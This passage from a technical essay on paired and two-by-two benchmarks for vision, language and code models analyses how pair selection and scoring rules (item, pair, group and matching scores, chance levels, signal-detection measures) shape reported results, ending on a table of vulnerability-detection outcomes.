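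Many questions can form more than one pair, but each question should appear only once. Balepur and Rudinger treat the questions as points and draw a line between any two that can be paired. They then compute a *maximum matching*, the largest possible set of lines in which no two share a point. Taking pairs as they come can waste questions. If the only possible pairs are A with B, B with C, and C with D, taking B and C first leaves A and D without partners, while the maximum matching uses all four questions by pairing A with B and C with D.

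This produced 410 pairs, which use about 11% of the original questions. They are not a representative sample, because two of the six tests supplied 81% of the questions in the pairs, and the pairs include only four of the 1,838 questions from a test about everyday physics. But the wrong options do seem reasonable. Three doctoral students compared the wrong options of 50 questions with randomly chosen ones, and all three found the mined options significantly more plausible.

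Balepur and Rudinger then ranked twelve language models on the original questions and on the pairs. The two rankings were very similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, where 1 means the same order. Balepur and Rudinger conclude that none of the models owed its rank mainly to shortcuts in the options. That seems right, but similar rankings are weaker evidence about the scores. If all twelve models gained ten points from the same shortcut, removing it would lower their scores but leave their order unchanged.

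The mined pairs are also far from minimal, since the whole question varies. A program can get both example questions right using only the fact that "puddle" often occurs near "rain" and "laundry" near "sun".

*A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) presents a much larger set of pairs for videos, with 55,000 items. The videos come from nine sources, including first-person recordings, robot data and tests of intuitive physics from cognitive science. Each item has a partner with the same question, a visually similar video and the opposite answer. Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* for the benchmark describes the pairing as automatic.

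On Minimal Video Pairs, people reached a *pair accuracy* of 92.9% and the best open model at the time 40.2%. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which both items are answered correctly, and random guessing would score 25%. Smaller models show no sign of rapid progress. In November 2026, *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) quoted 44.5% for Meta's V-JEPA 2 and 43.2% for its successor, V-JEPA 2.1. Both were combined with an eight-billion-parameter language model, so their scores are a poor guide to what the largest current systems can do.

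*NaturalBench* (2024) uses models both to find the pairs and to write the questions. A program searched Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, using CLIP and BLIP-2, two models that can rate how well a caption fits an image. Two photographs qualified as a pair if each model gave at least one of the photographs or captions a higher score with the wrong counterpart than with its own. This gave about 2,000 pairs, of which annotators discarded around 800 because one caption could describe both photographs.

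ChatGPT then received the two captions, without the photographs, and wrote two questions. The answer to one is "yes" for the first photograph and "no" for the second, and the other has the reverse answers. The two photographs and two questions make a two-by-two group. Some groups have multiple-choice questions, with the correct letters alternating in the same way. A second collection of photographs brought the English part of the benchmark to 7,600 items, and Chinese and Hindi questions brought the total to 10,000.

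*Group accuracy* is the share of groups in which all four items are answered correctly. On the English items, people scored 92.1%, OpenAI's 2025 model o3 scored 55.1%, and the older GPT-4o scored 39.6%. Random guessing would score 6.3%.

### Four checks

The two items in a pair should differ only in what decides the answer. Any other difference could be a cue that pairing does not cancel. Two similar photographs can still differ in lighting, background and the number of people, whereas an edited sentence may differ from the original by one word.

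One way to check the pairs is to record what changes in each, which Gardner and colleagues recommend doing while writing the edits. The record also lets scores be compared by type of edit. On DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic, their model scored 47.3% on items where they had changed the order of events and 67.5% where they had added a step of reasoning. Another check is to train a simple program to tell originals from partners. If it succeeds, the partners have a recognisable style, and a model might use that style to tell when to reverse its shortcut.

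To check that each answer is unambiguous, someone who did not make the pair should answer each item without seeing its partner or the intended answer. Anyone who sees both items can use the difference between them to work out which answer the author had in mind. In VQA v2, this check found that both photographs had the same answer in 9% of pairs. *NaturalBench* had two annotators answer each item, with "unanswerable" as an option, and kept the item only if both chose the same answer. If they disagreed, ChatGPT wrote a new question, up to three times.

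Errors in the answer key distort pair scores more than single-item scores. If 5% of the answers are wrong and the errors are independent, about 10% of pairs and 19% of two-by-two groups contain at least one wrong answer. A perfect system would then score about 90% on pairs and 81% on groups.

**Do people solve both items?** If people fail on the partner items, a model's failure on them is hard to interpret. For Balanced COPA, three crowdworkers answered each of 100 original items and 100 items from the balanced set. Their majority answer was right for all of the original items and 97% of the balanced ones, but agreement between workers fell from 0.97 to 0.80, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance level. One cause is that small differences are easy to miss. In one pair, the correct answer is that the speaker is curious after receiving "a package" in the mail, but takes it to the post office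 after receiving "someone's package".

Human and model scores should be calculated with the same scoring rule. On the English items of *NaturalBench*, people got 97.5% of the single items right but only 92.1% of the groups. Comparing a model's group accuracy with the first figure would exaggerate how far the model is behind people. The 97% for Balanced COPA is the score of a majority vote among three people, which is likely to be more accurate than one person's answers, so it probably overestimates an individual's score.

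**Do partial-input baselines fall to chance?** A baseline that sees only the shared part must score 50% on complete pairs with two possible answers. A clearly higher score means something went wrong in the construction, as with the 61% for "yes" in VQA v2. *NaturalBench* trained GPT-3.5 on the questions and answers from half the benchmark, without the images, and it did no better than chance on the other half. On six earlier image benchmarks, the same procedure beat chance by a wide margin and sometimes matched a model trained with the images.

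The other baseline, which sees only the varied part, is at least as important, because a simple flipped pair doesn't guarantee that this baseline will score at chance. With videos, it helps to remove information step by step. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, lists baselines that see only the text, a single frame, or the frames in shuffled order. If two videos differ only in the order of events, a model that gets the frames in random order should score at chance. If it doesn't, something other than the order distinguishes the videos.

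Researchers who train a baseline on part of a paired test need to keep both items of each pair on the same side of the split, as Kavumba and colleagues did. Otherwise, the baseline may be trained on one item and tested on its partner. A baseline that memorizes which option was correct will then choose the wrong one and score below chance, while one that learns that paired items have opposite answers can score far above chance.

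### Choosing between the methods

Automation saves less human work than one might expect. *NaturalBench* took around 500 hours of annotators' time at 14 dollars an hour, or about 7,000 dollars. Even spread over all 10,000 items, that is three minutes per item, as long as a slow edit in Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the contrast sets started from finished tests and the 500 hours include work on items that were later discarded. Automation seems mainly to reduce the need for expertise, since checking a yes-no question about a photograph doesn't require the specialist knowledge needed to edit a sentence for a parser.

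In 2020, Gardner and colleagues also argued that a program could rarely change the correct answer to an item reliably, because the program would need the ability that the test was supposed to measure. Current language models can make many of these edits, but a model that can write an item and its answer can probably also solve it. NaturalBench avoids this problem by giving ChatGPT captions that the tested models don't get, so ChatGPT can write a difficult question about two photographs without seeing them.

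Choosing between minimal and natural pairs also involves a trade-off. Real photographs are closer to what a system will process in use, but they differ in many incidental ways, and some useful partners don't exist. The workers on VQA v2 could not find a picture of a banana that wasn't yellow, which would expose a model that answers from general knowledge. An editor could make one, but a model might then fail because the picture is strange rather than because it can't distinguish colours. Minimal edits seem the better choice for testing a narrow ability, provided that people find both items equally easy. Natural pairs are better for estimating how often a system will fail in practice, but they also have to be a fair sample of the situations in which it will be used.

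Selecting pairs that current models get wrong makes such an estimate impossible. Suppose two models, A and B, each get 80% of all pairs right, and their errors are independent. If we keep only the pairs that A gets wrong, A scores 0% and B still scores 80%, although they are equally good. In practice, different models make some of the same errors, so B's score falls too, and it falls most if B resembles A. For this reason, Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the editing, except for a few trial edits to learn which kinds of change were worth the effort.

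*NaturalBench* includes an experiment that shows how much selection matters. Its makers had GPT-4 write questions for randomly combined photographs from Flickr30K as well, and compared group accuracy on the two sets:

| Model | Random pairs | Pairs that confused CLIP and BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT (Mistral-7B) | 86.0% | 15.9% |
| InternLM-XC2-7B | 84.5% | 29.0% |
| InternVL-Chat-V1.2-Plus | 83.0% | 27.8% |
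| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 80.7% | 15.2% |
| Phi-3-Vision | 75.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-4o | 72.5% | 38.3% |
| BLIP-3 | 69.0% | 15.2% |

The paper presents this as evidence that the search is necessary, and in one respect it is. Two random photographs differ in almost every way, so a model can tell them apart without relying on any fine detail. Photographs that confuse CLIP tend to be similar, which is what a flipped pair needs. But the models' ranking also changes. GPT-4o is the best of the seven on the selected pairs and the second worst on the random ones, while LLaVA-NeXT moves from the lower half to first place. The ranking therefore depends partly on how the pairs were chosen, and GPT-4o's score of 38% on the selected pairs doesn't mean that it fails on 62% of ordinary pairs of photographs.

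It would be safer to select pairs by a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on whether a model gets them wrong, as Goyal and colleagues did with their 24 nearest photographs. A benchmark that does use models' errors should at least leave those models out of the ranking. When NaturalBench turned its photographs and captions into a separate matching test, it excluded the version of CLIP that had helped to choose the pairs.

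## Scoring rules and what a guesser earns under each

The choice of scoring rule can change a result as much as the choice of pairs. On TimeBlind, a video benchmark made of two-by-two groups, the same set of answers from Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 76.2% of the items right but all four items right in only 48.2% of the groups. To judge either figure, we need to know what different kinds of guesser would score under the same rule.

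### Counting items, pairs and groups

For each flipped pair, let c₁ be 1 if the system answers the first item correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and define c₂ in the same way for the second item. Then

item accuracy = average of (c₁ + c₂)/2 over all pairs,

pair accuracy = average of c₁ × c₂ over all pairs.

The product c₁ × c₂ is 1 only if both answers are right. For two-by-two groups, item accuracy is the average of (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄)/4, and group accuracy is the average of c₁ × c₂ × c₃ × c₄.

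Item accuracy doesn't determine pair accuracy. Let R be pair accuracy, the share of pairs with both answers right, and let U be the share with exactly one right. A pair with one right answer adds half as much to item accuracy as a pair with two, so item accuracy A equals R + U/2, an identity that Jiang and Zhai use in their study of people standing in a line. When A is at least 50%, pair accuracy can be anywhere from 2A − 1 to A. If A is 75%, for example, pair accuracy is 50% when every wrong answer falls in a different pair and 75% when both answers are wrong in every pair that contains an error. With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1 got 73.1% of single items right, so its pair accuracy had to be between 46.2% and 73.1%, and it was 56.8%. The two versions in each of Jiang and Zhai's pairs have the same correct answer, but the identity holds for any kind of pair.

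### What different guessers score

On yes-no pairs, a constant answerer has an item accuracy of 50% and a pair accuracy of zero.

A less rigid guesser answers each item independently, saying "yes" with the same probability p every time. Its expected item accuracy is 50% for any p. To get both items in a pair right, it has to say "yes" to the item whose answer is "yes" and "no" to the other, which happens with probability p(1 − p). This is largest at p = ½, where it is 25%. It falls to 21% at p = 0.7, 9% at p = 0.9, and zero at p = 1, where the guesser always says "yes".

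In practice, p may depend on the shared part. A model might say "yes" to every question about colour and "no" to every question about number. If half the questions are of each kind, it says "yes" half of the time, like someone tossing a coin, but it still gets no pairs right. The expected pair accuracy of such a guesser is the average of p(1 − p) over the pairs, which equals

m(1 − m) − (variance of p),

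where m is the average of p. The overall share of "yes" answers therefore gives only an upper limit on the pair accuracy of a guesser.

With K options, a guesser who picks uniformly at random gets 1/K of the items right and gets both items right in 1/K² of the pairs, which is 6.25% of pairs for four options and 1% for ten. A guesser who can rule out some options scores higher. Suppose the correct answers in a pair are "left" and "right", and the other two options are "up" and "down". If nothing in the video moves up or down, a guesser can toss a coin between "left" and "right" for each item and get both right in 25% of the pairs.

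If a guesser ignores the varied part and answers the two items independently, it chooses the correct answer to one item with some probability x and the correct answer to its partner with some probability y. These are different options, so x + y is at most 1, and the probability of getting both right, xy, is at most ¼. This limit holds for any number of options and any bias.

Whether guesses are independent matters because some tests repeat a question with the same correct answer. Cavalin and colleagues calculate that someone guessing among five options has about a one in ten million chance of getting ten versions of a question right, which assumes a fresh guess each time. Someone who guesses once and repeats that option has a one in five chance of getting all ten right. In a flipped pair, repeating an option guarantees an error because the correct answer changes.

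A guesser who tosses a coin for each item gets all four yes-no items in a group right with probability 1/16, or 6.25%, and benchmarks usually give this as the chance level. But a guesser who understands the questions can do better. Suppose each group has two videos, one of a girl speeding up and one of her slowing down, and two questions, "Does the girl speed up?" and "Does the girl slow down?". The table shows the expected scores of four guessers who can't tell the videos apart.

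| Guesser | Items | Pairs sharing a question | Pairs sharing a video | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin for every item | 50% | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Always says "yes" | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Picks "speeds up" or "slows down" at random for each video and answers both questions to match | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Assumes that the girl speeds up in both videos | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

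All four guessers get half of the items right. The one who picks at random for each video gets 25% of the groups right, four times the usual chance level, because one correct pick gets two items right. No guesser who ignores the difference between the videos can expect to get more than 25%, since a group only counts as right if the same question is answered correctly for both videos.

### Equal ability, unequal scores

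Real systems usually fall between a guesser and a perfect system. Suppose a system can truly tell apart a share k of the pairs and gets both items right in those. In the remaining pairs it either repeats one answer or tosses a coin for each item. Either way, it gets half of the remaining items right on average, so its item accuracy is

k + (1 − k)/2 = (1 + k)/2.

Its pair accuracy is k if it repeats one answer and k + (1 − k)/4 if it tosses coins. Here are three such systems on a test with 100 pairs:

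| System | Pairs it can tell apart | Other pairs | Item accuracy | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | always "yes" | 70% | 40% |
| B | 40 | tosses a coin | 70% | 55% |
| C | 20 | tosses a coin | 60% | 40% |

A has a strong response bias and B has none, but item accuracy alone doesn't show this difference. A can also tell apart twice as many pairs as C, even though the two look equal on pair accuracy alone.

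Doubling item accuracy and subtracting 1 gives the correct k for all three systems. This works because a guesser with any bias p is equally likely to get both items of a pair right or both wrong. Since 2A − 1 equals R − D, subtracting the pairs with two wrong answers removes, on average, the pairs with two correct guesses. The calculation fails if a system notices the difference between the paired items but draws the wrong conclusion from it, because its double errors then don't come from guessing.

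Pair accuracy is stricter than item accuracy, but that doesn't make it better for every purpose. It is the right score for someone who needs a system to get both cases right and doesn't care how it fails. It is less suited to measuring how many differences the system can detect, because the score depends partly on what the system does when it can't detect one.

### The scores side by side on TimeBlind

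*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 600 pairs of short videos. The videos in each pair show the same people, objects and background and differ only in what happens over time. In one pair, somebody shakes a cup in the first video and holds it still in the second. Each pair comes with two questions, and the correct answer to each question changes from one video to the other. Asking both questions about both videos gives 2,400 items in total. In the main test, the models received one frame per second.

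| System | Items | Pairs sharing a question | Pairs sharing a video | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.3% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% | 60.2% | 66.0% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5 | 77.3% | 58.5% | 67.2% | 46.3% |
| Molmo2 (8B) | 68.7% | 41.0% | 52.4% | 31.2% |
| PLM-8B | 60.6% | 24.4% | 32.3% | 13.9% |
| F-16 (7B) | 60.5% | 23.5% | 39.7% | 14.5% |
| LLaVA-Video (7B) | 57.8% | 18.1% | 34.8% | 9.6% |
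| Keye-VL-1.5 (8B) | 55.6% | 17.5% | 26.5% | 6.6% |

The human figures combine answers from four people, none of whom saw more than one item from the same group. None of the models is newer than 2025, so the table is more useful for comparing scoring rules than for judging the best systems of late 2026. GPT-5 scores higher than Gemini 3 Pro on items but lower on groups, so the choice of rule affects the ranking.

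The last four models score above 50% on items but below 25% on pairs that share a question. This is possible because only an unbiased guesser is expected to get 25% of pairs right, and these models mostly give the same answer to both items in a pair. PLM-8B has an item accuracy of 60.6%, which corresponds to knowing k = 21.2% of pairs. If it tossed a coin for each item in the other pairs, its pair accuracy would be about 41%. If it gave the same answer to both items instead, its pair accuracy would be 21.2%, close to the 24.4% it actually scored. By the identity A = R + U/2, it got exactly one item right in 72% of these pairs, compared with 50% for coin tossing. So it detects some of the differences, and it would have scored higher on pairs if it had guessed at random whenever it detected none.

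GPT-5 without the video is a clearer example of a guesser. Given only the question, it answered 47.3% of the items correctly and got both items right in 9.4% of the pairs that share a question. A guesser with a fixed bias would get the same pair score if it gave one answer about nine times out of ten. GPT-5 may instead have answered some questions the same way every time and varied its answers to others, which would lower its pair accuracy just as much.

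Every model tested was less accurate on pairs that share a question than on pairs that share a video. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the models rely on patterns in the text more than they misread the video. The table of guessers suggests that part of the gap may have a simpler cause. A model that can't see whether the girl speeds up or slows down can still recognise that the two questions contradict each other. If it gives them opposite answers, it has an even chance of getting both right for a given video. GPT-5 shows some of this effect when it receives the question and a single random frame, scoring 32.3% on pairs that share a video and 14.8% on pairs that share a question. Pairs that share a question are therefore more informative in a test of whether models follow events over time.

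The gap between item and group accuracy is doubtful evidence for Li and colleagues' further claim that shortcuts lie behind the high item scores. Any system that makes mistakes will show some gap. If Gemini 3 Pro had a 76.2% chance of being right on every item, independently of the others, it would get about 34% of the groups, well below its actual 48.2%. And on complete flipped pairs, a shortcut that uses only the question can't raise item accuracy above 50%. When the researchers shuffled the frames, which removes the order of events but keeps everything else, GPT-5 scored 49.6% on items and 3.0% on groups, so the 77.3% it reached with the frames in order must come largely from information about that order. Gemini 3 Pro's 76.2% is better read as a sign that it detects the decisive difference in about half of the pairs, a rate closer to its group accuracy than the item score is.

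Group accuracy also varied with the frame rate. At five frames per second, it rose to 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and 51.0% for GPT-5, but it dropped back for both at ten.

### Comparing similarity scores

Some two-by-two tests don't ask for answers at all. In *Winoground*, Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022) present 400 groups of two images and two captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The model gives each of the four combinations of image and caption a number, its similarity score, which should be higher if the caption fits the image. Call the scores of the two correct combinations a and d. Let b be the score of the first caption with the second image, and c the score of the second caption with the first image:

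| | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| **First caption** | a (correct) | b |
| **Second caption** | c | d (correct) |

Winoground has three scores, each of which is the share of groups that meet a condition:

- The *text score* requires that each image has a higher score with its own caption than with the other one: a > c and d > b.
- The *image score* requires that each caption has a higher score with its own image: a > b and d > c.
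- The *group score* requires all four of these comparisons to come out right.

If a model assigns the four numbers at random, each of the two comparisons behind the text score comes out right with probability ½. The comparisons involve different numbers, so they are independent, and both come out right with probability ¼. The same holds for the image score.

The chance level of the group score is 1/6, or 16.67%. Multiplying the chance levels of the text and image scores would give 1/16, but the two scores aren't independent, because they use the same four numbers. If a is greater than c, then a is probably high, which makes it more likely to exceed b as well. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) gives a simple derivation. All four comparisons come out right exactly when a and d are the two highest numbers, which happens in four of the 24 possible orders. A random scorer that meets the condition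 for the text score therefore also meets the one for the image score two times out of three.

This is also why the same two-by-two layout has a chance level of 6.25% when models answer "yes" or "no". A model answers "yes" if its score for an image and caption is above a fixed cut-off, say 0.5. To answer all four items correctly, it has to score both correct combinations above that cut-off and both wrong ones below it. Winoground's group score only requires that some cut-off separates them, and that cut-off can be different for every group, so a general tendency to answer "yes" doesn't lower the group score.

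In the original Winoground tests, the image-recognition model CLIP had a text score of 30.75%, an image score of 10.50% and a group score of 8.00%. None of the models reached the 16.67% chance level for groups. The best got 14.50%, while people scored 85.50%. A score this far below chance doesn't necessarily mean that a model has less information than a random scorer. If a model scores the caption and the image separately and adds the results, the same image will score higher with both captions, so the model's image score will be zero. Thrush and colleagues noticed something similar for groups whose two images come from the same photo series. Most models had a group score of zero on these, apparently because they favoured one image or caption regardless of what it was paired with.

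The same caution applies to newer results. Delisle and Perona built 1,776 groups from generated images and edited copies in which, for example, a red tin becomes blue. On average, about 8% of the pixels change, compared with 97% in earlier benchmarks. They tested 22 models that turn images and captions separately into lists of numbers and compare the lists. All scored at or below chance under Winoground's rules. This is strong evidence that the models can't reliably pick the right image or caption, but it doesn't show that the edit has no effect on the scores they give image-caption pairs.

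### The dispute over the group score

Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, object that the group score makes models look worse than they are. There are only two ways to assign the two captions to the two images, one to each, so they propose to count a group as correct if the right assignment has the higher total:

a + d > b + c.

A random scorer meets this condition half of the time. With three images and three captions, it passes with probability 1/60 under the group rule and 1/6 under the matching rule. It is therefore ten times as likely to pass under the matching rule, compared with three times as likely with two images and two captions.

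Here is an invented example of a group that counts as correct only under the matching rule:

| | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| **First caption** | 0.34 (correct) | 0.29 |
| **Second caption** | 0.31 | 0.28 (correct) |

The model gives the first image the higher score with either caption, so this group fails the image score. It also fails the text score, because the second image scores higher with the wrong caption. But the correct combinations add up to 0.62 and the wrong ones to 0.60, because the model scores the first image 0.05 higher than the second when the caption describes it and only 0.03 higher when it doesn't. The matching rule is attractive because any fixed preference for an image or a caption adds the same amount to both totals and cancels. The rule measures whether the fit between image and caption moves the scores in the right direction, even slightly.

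On Winoground, GPT-4.1 scores 69.75% under the group rule and 91.38% under the matching rule. Much of this increase comes from the higher chance level, since a random scorer would gain 33 points from switching rules alone. The next table rescales the results as *Geometric Parrots* did, but uses the chance level as the baseline, so random scoring gives 0% and a perfect score gives 100%.

| Model | Group score | Rescaled | Matching score | Rescaled |
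|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.75% | 64% | 91.38% | 83% |
| SigLIP-L16 | 13.00% | −4% | 69.50% | 39% |
| SigLIP-B16 | 10.25% | −8% | 67.00% | 34% |
| CLIP-B16 | 7.25% | −11% | 60.00% | 20% |

All four models still score higher under the matching rule after rescaling. The three smaller models move from below chance to clearly above it, so Zhu and colleagues are right that the group score missed some ability. But the 67% for SigLIP-B16, an image-matching model, is much less impressive than it sounds, because a system that recognised a third of the groups and guessed the rest with a 50% chance of being right would score about the same.

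The main objection is that the matching rule supplies information that the original task withholds. Thrush and colleagues had models score one image and one caption at a time. A model had no way of knowing that a second image existed, let alone that each caption belonged to exactly one of the two. Under the matching rule, it no longer has to judge both images correctly. The condition a + d > b + c is the same as

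(a − c) + (d − b) > 0,

where a − c is the model's margin in favour of the right caption for the first image, and d − b is the same margin for the second. A large correct margin can outweigh a smaller wrong one. Imagine a model that recognises the right caption for one image in every group with great confidence and has only a slight, random preference for the other. Its text score would be 50%, but under the matching rule it would get every group right, because settling one image settles the other by elimination. This is the same advantage that a system has on a flipped pair if it sees both items and knows that their answers are opposite. Every group that meets the group rule also meets the matching rule, so GPT-4.1's gain of 21.6 points consists entirely of groups in which it got at least one of the four comparisons wrong.

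Zhu and colleagues respond with a step they call SimpleMatch, in which the model chooses an assignment for each group and then trains on its own choices until its similarity scores agree with them. It then gets the same groups right under the original group rule, without any outside information about which assignments are correct. They treat this as proof that the model had the ability all along. However, by their own calculation, the same procedure would raise a random scorer's group score from 1/6 to 1/2, so the increase can't all be hidden ability. Although the training adds no correct answers, it builds in the knowledge that each caption has exactly one image.

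A further experiment by Zhu and colleagues removes the groups and has SigLIP-B16 assign all the captions in a benchmark to all the images at once. On Winoground, it gets 44.38% right, compared with 67% when the groups are given. On MMVP-VLM, another test of similar images, its score falls from 81.48% to 39.63%. On ColorSwap, where the two captions swap colours between objects, it stays at 88%. The drops don't isolate the benefit of being given the groups, because the model also has to choose among hundreds of images. The experiment also doesn't answer the objection about one-to-one assignment, since each caption can still go to only one image.

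The Winoground result is also little evidence that SigLIP-B16 can tell the two images of a group apart. A model that always found the right group and then picked one of its two images at random would score 50%, more than SigLIP-B16's 44.38%. SigLIP-B16's 88% on ColorSwap is far above 50%, so it must be using the differences within groups on that benchmark.

Zhu and colleagues then repeat the training in rounds. In each round, they keep only the assignments in which the winning total is clearly ahead and train the model on those, then accept narrower margins in the next round. This raises SigLIP-B16 from 67% to 72.5% on Winoground. It also helps on tests with one image and several captions, where the group and matching rules give identical results, so those gains can't come from a change of rule. They do come from training on the test material, however, and comparing them with the scores of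 models without that training would be misleading.

There is a good argument for matching in some cases. In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) found groups in which a caption describes both images acceptably, or neither quite well, so even a perfect judge needs to see both captions and both images together. One caption reads "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them". All ten people who judged it accepted it for both images, including the one in which someone else is seen through the magnifying glass. Thrush and colleagues used the share of people who said "yes" as the human similarity score, so the two images tied and the group counted as a failure. People preferred the correct image for the other caption, so they would have passed under the matching rule.

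The claim that GPT-4.1 is the first model to beat people on Winoground compares scores under different rules. GPT-4.1 scored 91.38% under the matching rule, while the human score of 85.50% is under the group rule. The human score under the matching rule can't be lower than 85.50% and is probably higher, and Thrush and colleagues expected people to do substantially better if they saw both images and both captions at once. Under the group rule, GPT-4.1 scored 69.75%, about 16 points below the human score. Among open models, the best group-rule score reported in *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026) is 66.0%.

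The appropriate rule depends on what the model is for. Someone who has two photographs and two captions, and knows that each caption belongs to a different photograph, can use a model that scores well on matching. An image search engine has to rank all its images for one query at a time. If it favours a certain photograph regardless of the query, it will return that photograph for the wrong caption too. This would not be an error under the matching rule, so the image score is the relevant one for search.

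## Telling a biased answerer from one that cannot see the difference

A system that always gives the same answer and one that guesses at random both get about half of the items in flipped pairs right. The first never changes its answer within a pair, whereas the second produces a *reversal* in about a quarter of the pairs, giving each item its partner's correct answer. Counting unchanged answers and reversals separately helps explain why a system's score is low.

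### What the two answers reveal together

With two possible answers, a system gets both items right, reverses them, or gives the same answer twice. The pairs given the same answer twice are the only ones with exactly one right answer, so the identity A = R + U/2 becomes

pair accuracy = item accuracy − ½ × (share of pairs given the same answer).

The three shares add up to 100%, so a system's item accuracy and pair accuracy are enough to work out how often it repeated an answer and how often it reversed a pair.

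In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) tested whether language models keep track when a user changes their mind. Each dialogue mentions two values for the same thing, such as two price ranges for a restaurant, and a final cue determines which one now applies. The two dialogues in a pair differ only in that cue. The table shows results for four of the eight models on 480 pairs. Its last two columns are calculated from the others, assuming that every wrong answer was the other value in the dialogue.

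| Model | Items right | Pairs right | Same answer twice | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-IT | 43.4% | 2.7% | 81% | 16% |
| Llama-8B-IT | 46.3% | 21.0% | 50% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B-IT | 58.0% | 25.8% | 64% | 10% |
| Llama-70B-IT | 84.2% | 72.1% | 24% | 4% |

Qwen-7B-IT and Llama-8B-IT differ by only three points in item accuracy, but Llama-8B-IT gets almost eight times as many pairs right. Llama-8B-IT's results look much like coin tossing, which would get 25% of pairs right, give the same answer to both items in 50%, and reverse the answers in 25%. Qwen-7B-IT mostly gives the same value whatever the final cue is. It also reverses about six times as many pairs as it gets right, whereas a guesser would do both equally often. When the cue does affect Qwen-7B-IT's answer, it seems to usually push it in the wrong direction.

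### Hits and false alarms

Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two cases apart from the tendency to prefer one answer. A "yes" to an item whose correct answer is "yes" is a *hit*, and a "yes" to an item whose correct answer is "no" is a *false alarm*. On any test with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" items, including a paired test, item accuracy is (1 + H − F)/2, where H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate.

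H and F don't determine pair accuracy, but they limit it. To get a pair right, a system needs a hit on one item and no false alarm on the other. This can't happen more often than either of them alone, so pair accuracy is at most the smaller of H and 1 − F. For the lower limit, note that H is the share of pairs with both answers right plus the share with "yes" twice, while F is the share of reversals plus the share with "yes" twice. Subtracting one from the other gives

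pair accuracy − share of reversals = H − F.

The share of reversals can't be negative, so pair accuracy is at least H − F. Altogether,

max(0, H − F) ≤ pair accuracy ≤ min(H, 1 − F).

The theory assumes that a system collects some amount of evidence for "yes" and says "yes" if the amount exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies this idea to when language models act, gives the usual formulas:

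d′ = z(H) − z(F),

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F)).

Here z(x) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share x of the area to its left, so z(0.5) = 0. The *sensitivity* d′ measures how far the evidence on "yes" items lies above the evidence on "no" items. The *criterion* c measures where the threshold lies. It is zero for a system with no overall bias, positive for one biased toward "no", and negative for one biased toward "yes".

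Suppose two systems answer 100 flipped pairs. System X answers "yes" to 69 of the "yes" items and 31 of the "no" items. System Y answers "yes" to 93 of the "yes" items and 69 of the "no" items.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity d′ | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Criterion c | 0 | −0.99 |
| Item accuracy | 69% | 62% |
| Possible range of pair accuracy | 38% to 69% | 24% to 31% |
| Pair accuracy if the two answers are independent | 48% | 29% |

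The two systems are equally sensitive, but Y answers "yes" on less evidence. This lowers its item accuracy by seven points, but it limits its pair accuracy to at most 31%, because Y answers "no" to only 31 of the "no" items.

These formulas for d′ and c assume that the evidence varies equally on both kinds of item. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) tested this assumption using language models' confidence in their right and wrong answers. Equal variation would give a slope of 1, but the measured slopes were between 0.52 and 0.84. If the same holds for yes-no items, d′ will change somewhat when only the threshold moves, which makes two systems with different biases harder to compare.

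A researcher can calculate H and F without pairing items, but these values can miss a bias that depends on the question. A system that says "yes" to every question about colour and "no" to every question about number has H = F = 0.5 and c = 0 if both kinds are equally common, just like a coin tosser. Only the pairs show that it never changes its answer between the two items in a pair.

### Code models that flag everything or nothing

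PrimeVul is a dataset of program functions with and without security flaws. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) paired flawed functions with their fixed versions, keeping only pairs that share at least 80% of their text. They separated pairs where a model calls both functions vulnerable from pairs where it calls both safe.

In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) repeated this kind of test with 68 models and 1,000 pairs from several sources. They asked about each function three times and took the majority verdict. The table shows some results from each study, with item accuracy calculated from the pair outcomes.

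| Model | Pairs | Both right | Both "vulnerable" | Both "safe" | Reversed | Items right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2, trained on PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 2.3% | 8.2% | 88.3% | 1.2% | 50.5% |
| GPT-4, given two examples | PrimeVul | 5.1% | 71.6% | 21.5% | 1.8% | 51.7% |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | PrimeVul | 12.9% | 54.3% | 24.5% | 8.3% | 52.3% |
| Random guessing | PrimeVul | 22.7% | 26.2% | 26.4% | 24.7% | 49.0% |
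| GPT-5.2 | 2026 set | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2026 set | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 54.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 set | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 57.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 2026 set | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 60.9% |

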